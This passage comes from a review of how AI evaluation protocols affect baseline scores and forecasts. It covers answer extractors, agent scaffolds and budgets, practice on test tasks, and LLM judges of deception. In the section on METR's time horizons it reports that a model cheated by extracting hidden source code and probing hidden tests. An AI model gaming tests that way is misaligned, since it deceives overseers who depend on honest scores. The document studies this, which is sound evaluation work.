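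A prediction of a large gain from the low baseline of 30% will be right as long as the same extractor scores the later result and training teaches the model to put its answers in boxes. It will be wrong if the outcome is how useful the model is to people, who can read an answer without a box. In Lyu's ARC-Challenge example, the base model scores at most about 58% with a box-only extractor, 78.4% with Lyu's, and 87.0% with Qwen's. A developer could get most of the predicted gain by changing the extractor.

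Such errors also affect the choice of a model to train. Suppose that two base models have true accuracies of 60% and 50%, but the extractor recognises only half of the first model's correct answers and all of the second's. Their baseline scores are then 30% and 50%, so a developer who wants the strongest starting point will pick the second model, which is weaker. A developer who wants the most room to improve will pick the first because of its misleadingly low score, and will then credit the training with up to 30 points of accuracy that the model already had.

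Before training begins, a developer can measure the share of responses in which an extractor finds an answer. A low share can warn of a high format share. Lyu compared seven combinations of base model and extractor and found that the format share was lower where the extractor could read more of the base model's responses. That pattern rests mostly on Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. A low reading rate also doesn't show how many of the unread answers are correct, which the developer can learn only by rescoring the same responses with an extractor that can read them.

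## How scaffolds, tools and budgets change agent scores and forecasts

Changing an agent's scaffold, the software around it, requires a new run because the scaffold affects every step the agent takes. But an evaluator who distrusts an answer extractor can apply another one to the same stored text. Agent tests also involve more settings than single-response tests, so the protocol can affect a baseline score in more ways.

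### What a scaffold adds

A language model only produces text. The scaffold carries out the commands in that text, adds the results to the next prompt, and repeats this until the run ends. For *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple scaffold. It gives the model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. When the conversation outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the scaffold deletes the oldest messages but keeps the instructions. A run can use at most 50 messages and two million tokens.

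Each part can raise or lower a score. Tools let a model run tests on its own code, but a model that doesn't know a tool's format wastes steps on failed calls. Yu and colleagues' probes avoid this problem for base models by starting from a recorded run. Some scaffolds also have the model review its answer and try again, which helps only if the review is accurate, since a bad reviewer accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. The stopping rule also matters, because a model can leave errors in place by stopping too early or spoil a correct solution by continuing too long.

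Context management can affect scores even more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings, and its headline figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

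A budget limits how many tokens, how much time or how many attempts a model gets, while the scaffold determines what the model can do with them. The two interact, so a tight token limit would have hurt GPT-5.6 Sol more in the official scaffold, where it used six times as many tokens. A retry within a run also differs from a fresh attempt, because the model can learn from its earlier mistakes or get stuck on them.

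Published scores often reflect differences in scaffolds, tools and budgets as well as in models. The main leaderboard of SWE-bench, the family of software-repair tests that includes SWE-bench Verified, accepts anything from a simple loop to systems that make several attempts and review them. To compare models directly, its maintainers also run them all in one minimal command-line scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. When the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together in February 2026, scores improved significantly, but the results don't show which change was responsible. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organisation re-tested key models and removed the older results from its default graph.

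### Five models in three scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested how much the scaffold matters when the models and questions stay the same. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave five models 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 harder ones from Level 2, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds:

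- ReAct, a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model plans, acts and reviews its answer under three separate prompts.
- Planner-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out under a fresh prompt.

These are the Level 2 scores, in per cent, without the attempts that failed because of a software fault:

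| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |

A different model ranks first under each scaffold, but Sonnet is always fourth and Haiku always last. The rank correlation between any two scaffolds is 0.7.

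The changes at the top are less certain than they appear in the table. The leaders' confidence intervals overlap in every scaffold, and Opus's first place depends on how Starace treats the software fault, which affected only Claude models. The fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts in planner-actor-rater. If these count as wrong, Opus scores 69.8% and the order is the same as with ReAct. Opus would have needed to solve 22 of the 43 to pass GPT-5.5, which is plausible given its 84% success rate on the rest, unless the fault mostly occurred on hard questions.

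There is better evidence that the gaps between models change. GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 21 points with ReAct but trails by 6 with planner-actor-rater. Starace's statistical test rejects the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all models equally, however the faults are counted (p < 0.0001). ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so its results combine the effects of the loop and the tools. The other two scaffolds had identical tools, but moving from planner-actor-rater to planner-executor still lowered Haiku's score by 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11. Neither change is likely to be due to chance, so no single correction could convert scores from one of these scaffolds to the other.

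Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. It did not hold on Level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Opus's small gap on Level 1 may be a ceiling effect, since it scored above 80% in all three scaffolds. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, so the gaps could differ in ordinary use.

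Smaller models did gain more in another comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The largest model's score rose from 50.5% in Terminus-2 to 54.7% in Codex, the mini version's from 38.3% to 50.7%, and the nano version's from 37.4% to 52.1%. Nano overtook mini, but they were only about a point apart in each scaffold. Using the Terminus-2 scores to predict the Codex scores would have underestimated each of the two smaller models by more than 12 points.

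### When rankings survive a new scaffold

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, is more optimistic about rankings. The study covers 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks, and tests whether a new agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks can predict its score on all of them. Ndzomga prefers to keep only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail do little to distinguish them. A regression on the earlier agents' results then predicts the full score from the new agent's results on those tasks.

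To make the prediction harder, Ndzomga left out different groups of agents when choosing the tasks and fitting the regression:

| Agents left out | Rank correlation (ρ) | Variation in scores explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| A random fifth | 0.90 | 0.54 |

With an unfamiliar scaffold, predicted scores become much less accurate, but the predicted ranking of agents barely changes. On a web-browsing benchmark, R² was negative, so the predictions were worse than giving every agent the average score, yet the rank correlation ρ stayed above 0.90. This can happen if every prediction is too high by a similar amount.

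The new scaffold may not be the main reason for the drop in R², since leaving out a random fifth of the agents lowered it even more. The smallest benchmark has 13 agents, so a fifth is two or three, and R² is very unstable with so few. The table's results are also somewhat optimistic because they use the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark. Averaged over all the methods, ρ is 0.87 and R² is 0.50 for unfamiliar scaffolds.

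Part of the rank correlation is also built in, because the chosen tasks count towards the full score. Even if agents didn't differ in ability, and results on different tasks were independent and equally variable, the score on k of m tasks would correlate with the full score at √(k/m). For Terminal-Bench, where the method keeps 39 of 89 tasks, that is 0.66. The rank correlation there is 0.98 with unfamiliar scaffolds, so the method also picks up real differences between agents. Terminal-Bench is the best test of new scaffolds because it has 23 of them, while the other seven benchmarks have two each.

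The larger limitation is that Ndzomga ranks each agent using its own runs in its own scaffold. A high ρ therefore shows that part of a test can replace the whole test, but not that a model will keep its rank in another scaffold. Ndzomga argues that rankings are safer than scores because stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the order. That is true when the protocol affects every model equally, but Starace's results show that scaffolds affect models differently. Any two of Starace's scaffolds agree on eight of the ten pairs of models, and all the disagreements are among the top three, the models a developer would be choosing between.

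Ndzomga's result supports using a short baseline test to rank finished agents, each tested with the scaffold it will be deployed with. This would cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% on the benchmarks that suit the method. The result doesn't help predict when agents will reach a fixed score, how many points a better scaffold will add, or which model will be best after a change of scaffold.

### Forecasting agent scores from release dates

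Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast absolute scores. They compared six methods and chose one with two steps. The first fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of the leading models over time. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' responses and pick the better one. The second step fits an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score:

Elo = a + b × date

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + d × Elo))).

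Substituting the first equation into the second shows that the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), rise in a straight line over time, which the method in effect extends.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by repeatedly fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. A method that replaced Elo with a summary of other benchmark scores had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but those scores were not available for all the leading models. These results are weak evidence for forecasts about agents a year ahead, because none of the six benchmarks tests agents and some test periods were only two months long.

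The forecasts also depend on elicitation, the effort put into bringing out what a model can do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. Such systems often use more computing time as well as better prompts and tools, so the gap reflects both scaffold and budget. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made a "low-elicitation" forecast from 17 models in their own scaffold and a "high-elicitation" forecast that added the best results from public leaderboards.

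The forecast for January 2026 was 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high. The forecast date for reaching 90% was around March 2026 with high elicitation and January 2028 with low. The low-elicitation forecast therefore rises from 54% to 90% in two years, or about 1.0 a year in log-odds. The difference between 33% and 62.2% is 1.2 on the same scale. By this measure, a better scaffold and a bigger budget equalled about 14 months of progress in models.

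The high-elicitation forecast was about six points too high for January but nearly right for the spring. *SWE-bench Verified*, There's AI For That's table of developer-reported scores, gives 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April. Another compilation, insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% that month, so the score passed 90% within weeks of the predicted date. This is a good result for a forecast made a year earlier, but it covers only one benchmark, and the forecast's 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

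The low-elicitation forecast was far too low. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026, 16 months before the forecast date for simple agents to reach 90%. That result used mini-SWE-agent, a different minimal scaffold from the one Pimpale and colleagues used. They had warned that their method did not account for models trained to reason at length before acting. Such models may plan, test and retry without a scaffold that includes those steps, so a simple scaffold now limits them less. Later models may also have had more practice on similar problems. For either reason, a forecast can fail if it assumes that a weak scaffold will continue to lower scores by the same amount, even if its Elo trend is right.

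### Two scores on one day

The choice of score can also change a trend line without any error in forecasting. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the puzzle games reports results for one model in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. A separate setting controls how much the model reasons:

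| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard scaffold but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who measured the value of extra reasoning in one scaffold would therefore misjudge it in the other. The maximum effort setting cost the least in both.

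GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared this score with Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter, a rise of 92 points. With both models in the Standard scaffold, the rise is 55 points. The closest comparison in which both models have retained reasoning and compaction uses the 38.3% that OpenAI measured for Sol. That rise is about 62 points, though Sol's score is from the public games and Astra's is from a separate set. Astra is much better than Sol in all of these comparisons, but a trend line through the mixed scores would count 37 points of protocol effect as progress between models.

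The better scaffold depends on the purpose. ARC Prize prefers the Standard scaffold for comparing companies because all models get the same interface, and it now publishes both scores. A shared interface can disadvantage some models more than others, though, and OpenAI argues that an evaluation should match how people use its models, which are trained to keep their reasoning. For a forecast, the better baseline uses a scaffold similar to the one used for the outcome, but scaffolds can change quickly. The developers of Strands Agents, an agent-building toolkit, claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in their own scaffold, compared with 30.16% in the standard one. If this unverified result is right, a scaffold alone can lift an older model to Astra's level on these games.

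The safest way to extend a trend after changing the protocol is to retest the old models. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that speed up programs, treats scores from its two versions as not comparable, because the second changed the tasks, the scaffold for two models and the reasoning effort for two others. It also doesn't rank agents whose scores differ by only a few points in a single run.

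### Human time as a measure of difficulty

When evaluators estimate a task's difficulty from agents' results, a poor scaffold can make the task look hard. The time a skilled person needs doesn't depend on any model's scaffold, so it provides an outside measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of human completion time, which one can write as

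P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Measuring difficulty by human completion time makes the scale independent of the models, but the models' success rates still depend on the scaffold. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested, did less tuning for the others, and treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Human times are uncertain too, because they depend on who counts as an expert. A task that relies on a website can also become harder when the site changes.

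Some tasks are also much harder for models than their human times suggest. One researcher tried to identify them using METR's records of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. For each task, the researcher subtracted the success rate predicted by the fitted curve from the actual rate and averaged the differences over the models. GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and assessed about 25 features, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score and whether similar tasks are common in training. The three features chosen in advance as most promising had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was in the opposite direction from what was expected. Only one other feature, whether known methods are enough to solve the task, was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures.

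This null result is weak evidence that such features don't matter. METR's tasks are nearly all software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that a program can score, so they may be too similar to show an effect. GPT-5.4's yes-or-no judgements are also crude. And METR counts cheating as failure, so a task can look hard for a model that cheated on it but could have solved it honestly.

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules:

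| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, changing only the scoring rule would shift the estimate by the equivalent of about 18 months of progress. The scoring rule also determines whether Sol ranks behind or far ahead of Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

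METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is right for measuring whether a model completes tasks as instructed, but it underestimates ability if the model could have solved some of them honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solutions it never produced. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting estimates as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

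The scaffold may also have affected these figures. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a new prompt could change the measured horizon even if the model's ability and the human times stayed the same.

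## How prior practice on the test task distorts the baseline

A comparison between models can be unfair even when they all get the same prompt, scaffold and budget, because some have practised the test task and others haven't. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions has learned to reply with the letter of the right option, while one trained mostly on web pages may pick the wrong letter on questions it could otherwise answer correctly.

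### Test questions and test tasks

Researchers agree that test questions should never appear in a model's training data, since the model could memorise the answers. Training on the test task means training a model on the same kind of question in the same format, though not necessarily on questions from the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and regard the practice as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Qwen's developers, for example, included instructions and responses in pre-training. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures gave the best benchmark scores, which can unintentionally favour practice material.

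Unequal practice works like a hidden difference in protocol. Suppose that a test has four options per question, and that a model copes with the format on a share f of the questions and guesses on the rest. If a is the accuracy it would reach with the format fully learned, then

score = f·a + (1 − f)·0.25.

Here are two invented models, before and after enough practice to bring f to 1:

| Model | a | f before practice | Baseline | Score after practice | Gain |
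|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 90% | 61% | 65% | 4 |
| B | 75% | 60% | 55% | 75% | 20 |

Model A leads Model B by 6 points at baseline but trails by 10 after both have practised. The prompt was the same both times, but it lowered B's baseline score more than A's.

As with the six equal models, the baseline looks predictive if this hidden difference in practice persists. If later training removes the difference, the models with low baselines show the larger gains.

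Correcting directly for prior practice would require knowing what each model trained on, which most developers don't publish. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead fine-tune every model on the same practice material before the test, using enough that earlier differences in practice should no longer matter.

### The advantage of newer models

They tried this on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention training that could count as practice. To compare newer and older models fairly, they also had to account for the computing power used in pre-training, so they fitted

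A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r.

A is a model's accuracy on the test, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU. C is the pre-training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constant c_e is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and α is how much accuracy rises per unit of log C beyond that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. The full regression also has a noise term.

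In an invented example, α is 0.15 for each tenfold increase in compute and c_e is 22. An older model with 10²³ operations of compute should score 0.25 + 0.15 = 40%. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 47.3%, and an older model would need about three times the compute to match it.

The table shows θ in percentage points for MMLU and for GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems:

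| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| Newer and older models, after the same fine-tuning | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further fine-tuning of both | Under 1 | Under 1 |

The practice material for MMLU was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on this material improved older models much more than newer ones, and the advantage of newer models disappeared. The last two rows show a test of the method on models with a known difference in prior practice. Fine-tuning some of the older models created a gap much like the real one, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed it. This supports the assumption that practice eventually stops helping. If it kept helping, equal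 fine-tuning would not cancel an earlier head start.

Newer models might also have done better because they had memorised test questions. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept the questions but changed the format to "cloze", in which the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full answers instead of listing lettered options. Newer models had no significant advantage on MMLU in this format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they had no advantage in the usual cloze format but a large one when the same questions became multiple-choice. Memorised answers should help in both formats, so practice with multiple-choice questions is the better explanation.

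The evidence is weaker for GSM8K than for MMLU. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and the test format, so the older models may have caught up by learning what the newer ones already knew. The result is also less precise. In a related regression, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the remaining advantage on GSM8K at 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, compared with 0.9 for MMLU. A real advantage of up to about 6 points on GSM8K is therefore still possible.

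Equal practice also left part of the gap on two harder tests. The gap shrank by 19% on MMLU-Pro and by 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and both remaining gaps were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice material didn't suit MMLU-Pro, since most of the practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro's have ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro's questions to four options, the gap after practice fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but newer models may also be somewhat better at hard questions.

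### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some tests, small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly start to improve. Researchers call this emergence, and it makes baselines nearly useless for forecasting, because a score at chance doesn't show how much a larger model will improve. Before any practice, every Pythia model scored at about chance on MMLU, so the results didn't show whether making the models larger helped.

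Practice on the test task lowers the amount of pre-training compute at which scores begin to rise. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after it. Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 also followed similar trends after fine-tuning, though Qwen had looked far better before.

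A likely reason small models score near chance is that they have learned some of the answers but can't use the multiple-choice format. For example, they tend to choose option A whatever the question. Other researchers have attributed emergence to the use of accuracy as the measure, since accuracy gives no credit for a wrong answer that was nearly right. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp improvement on MMLU when they used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, so the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation.

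A developer can use this result to forecast how well a large model will do on a task after fine-tuning, by fine-tuning several small models on that task and extending the trend in their scores. The trend won't predict when a large model will manage the task without any practice.

### Rankings after equal practice

Practice changed the 56 models' rankings as well as their scores. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt examined whether rankings made after practice are more consistent across benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). They fine-tuned 61 models from six families separately for each of 24 benchmarks and tested the resulting 1,464 models.

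They measured agreement between two benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

The average τ across all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If no models are tied, the average share of model pairs on which two benchmarks disagree fell from 24% to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. It improved especially for NQ-Open, a question-answering test without multiple-choice options, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Noise explains little of the overall improvement, because the average τ still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when Zhang and colleagues counted models as tied unless their scores differed significantly.

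Zhang and colleagues excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning. Practice might do less to align model rankings on such tests, so excluding them may have strengthened the result. Most of the remaining 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to long written answers or agent tasks.

Equal practice through fine-tuning also strengthened the link between benchmark results and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and online questions from 2025, which none of the models could have seen in training. The average agreement between perplexity and benchmark rankings was 0.48 without fine-tuning and 0.74 with it.

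Comparing perplexity before fine-tuning with benchmark results after it is more useful for forecasting. The average τ was 0.78 for base models, which means that perplexity ranked about 89% of pairs correctly. The average was only 0.51 for models already trained to follow instructions, probably because that training improves benchmark scores but makes ordinary text harder for the model to predict.

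Perplexity did worse than chance in the study of 50 model variants, which all had one billion parameters. The largest of Zhang and colleagues' models has about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and this range of sizes probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results.

Size probably also explains much of another finding. Zhang and colleagues put all the scores in a table and used principal component analysis to see how much of the variation a single number per model could explain. In effect, this approximates each score as

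score of model j on benchmark i ≈ average score on i + wᵢ·gⱼ,

where gⱼ is the model's single number and wᵢ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it. This one factor explained 70% of the variation without fine-tuning and 86% with it. For the Qwen models alone, it explained 93% after fine-tuning. The factor rises with pre-training compute, so it may mostly separate large models from small ones. A developer choosing between two models of similar size may still need the other 14%.

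### Checkpoints of one model

Fine-tuning before the test can also change the ranking of checkpoints from a single training run, where developers' differences play no part. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model, reports the same kind of small fine-tuning on 23 checkpoints. The fine-tuning made two passes over the practice data for the 13 earlier checkpoints and one pass for the 10 later ones. Baseline scores correlated with scores after fine-tuning at ρ = 0.796 in the earlier group and 0.438 in the later one. In the earlier group, the checkpoint with the highest baseline score ranked third after fine-tuning, and the checkpoint that ranked first after fine-tuning had the sixth-highest baseline score.

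In the published scores, checkpoints with more pre-training tended to do better after fine-tuning. The rank correlation was about 0.96 in both groups, so the length of pre-training predicted the results better than the baseline scores did. One reason may be that the later checkpoints' baselines were all within 1.2 points of each other, while their scores after fine-tuning ranged over 3.3 points. A developer who looked only at the baselines might have concluded that the model had stopped improving and ended pre-training too early.

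The correlations may understate how well the baseline predicts later results, because the benchmarks differed before and after fine-tuning. The team also fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so some of the small swaps could be due to chance.

### Potential and released performance

A score after equal practice measures a model's potential, meaning how well it can do once someone has adapted it to a task, rather than how well it works as released. Of the two invented models, A is the better choice for someone who wants to use it immediately on questions in the test's format, and B is better for someone who plans to fine-tune it first. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score, since users need to know what a released model can do and developers need to know how well it can do after fine-tuning.

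Many evaluators can't measure a model's potential because they can't fine-tune it. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a service that trains it for the customer, and some commercial developers offer neither. It also requires suitable training data, and Zhang and colleagues found only 37 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples in a large evaluation library. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 GPU-hours fine-tuning their models and about 400 testing them.

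The fine-tuning recipe is also part of the protocol and can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. The result can also depend on which parts of the model the training changes. In tests of very small models, *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) found that results agreed best with pre-training perplexity when fine-tuning changed only the output layer. Fine-tuning the whole model can hide differences that pre-training created.

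The amount of practice can even decide which model wins. *No Second Run* describes scores during fine-tuning as

s(N) = b + k·log₁₀(N/N₀),

where N is the amount of practice, b is the score at the first measurement, N₀, and k is the gain for each tenfold increase. Suppose that one model has b = 50 and k = 4, while another has b = 40 and k = 10. The first leads until N is about 46 times N₀, and the second leads after that. An evaluator who stops early and one who stops late would recommend different models, even with the same data.

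Wang and Heckel avoid having to choose training data by using reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers the other questions many times, and the training rewards the most common answer to each, without using the answer key. On GSM8K, this took 6.6 times as much compute as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for supervised fine-tuning. The method doesn't suit programming tasks, where agreement between samples is a poor sign of correctness. The initial question can be essential, since one model trained without it learned to give appendicitis as the diagnosis in 99.93% of cases on a medical test.

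Training on a test's own questions, even without the answers, could inflate the scores. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly equal, which makes overfitting to particular questions unlikely.

They then used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other groups had trained to reason. In published results, those versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal practice, the lead nearly vanished, although a version trained on DeepSeek-R1 solutions kept its advantage. Equal practice also raised a Llama base model's MATH-500 score from a published 0.6% to 40.5%, while its trained version fell from 50.0% to 46.3%.

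Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their evidence doesn't fully separate the two, because the practice was reinforcement learning, which several of the other versions had also received. The base model may have caught up by learning what those versions had already learned. The published scores also come from different protocols, which could have inflated the original 27-point lead. Either way, the base model's low baseline was a poor guide to what it could do after a short round of training.

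## Whether safety probes predict later behaviour

Most of the tests discussed so far have right answers, so an evaluator can check a score against an answer key. A safety probe usually measures how often a model does something unwanted, such as deceiving a user or explaining how to commit a crime. Such probes often have no answer key, and another language model usually judges whether the behaviour occurred.

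### Judges and rare behaviour

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share r of its responses. If the judge catches a share s of these and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless responses, then

reported rate = s·r + f·(1 − r).

When misbehaviour is rare, most flags can be false alarms. A judge that catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would flag 1.09% of responses from a model that misbehaves 0.1% of the time, and 1.18% from a model that misbehaves twice as often. Few tests are large enough to detect such a small difference.

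Safety scores also tend to lie near 0% or 100%, where it is hard to tell which model is safer. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 responses will score zero on a 100-prompt test about nine times in ten, and a much safer model will nearly always score zero too. The difference still matters if the models go on to write millions of responses.

### Where judges draw the line

A judge also has to decide what counts as the behaviour. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this and other choices change a safety score. Its main example is deception. Grok-4.3 plays a user who talks to GPT-5.5 for up to six turns and may, for example, rely on its answer or assert something false. GPT-5.5 then judges the conversation on ten criteria, such as whether the model invented a source or claimed to have run code that it hadn't. A conversation counts as compliant only if it passes every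 criterion that applies, and 82% of the 120 conversations did.

Fogliato and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

| What changed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same judge, same conversations, five repeats) | 81% to 83% |
| New conversations from the same scenarios (three reruns) | 82% to 87% |
| GPT-5.5 plays the user | Above 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 judges the same conversations | 80% |
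| Grok-4.3 judges the same conversations | 95% |
| The judge needs less or more evidence to flag a conversation | About 80% to above 90% |

Some of the change with a new simulated user could be chance, because the conversations are new and each rate has a standard error of about 3 points. Variation between conversations can't explain the difference between judges, because they scored the same ones. Even judges with similar totals disagree about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus differ by two points overall, but they both flagged only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

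The choice of judge also changes which model looks most honest. These are the compliance rates, in per cent, for three models under three judges:

| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok-4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok-4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

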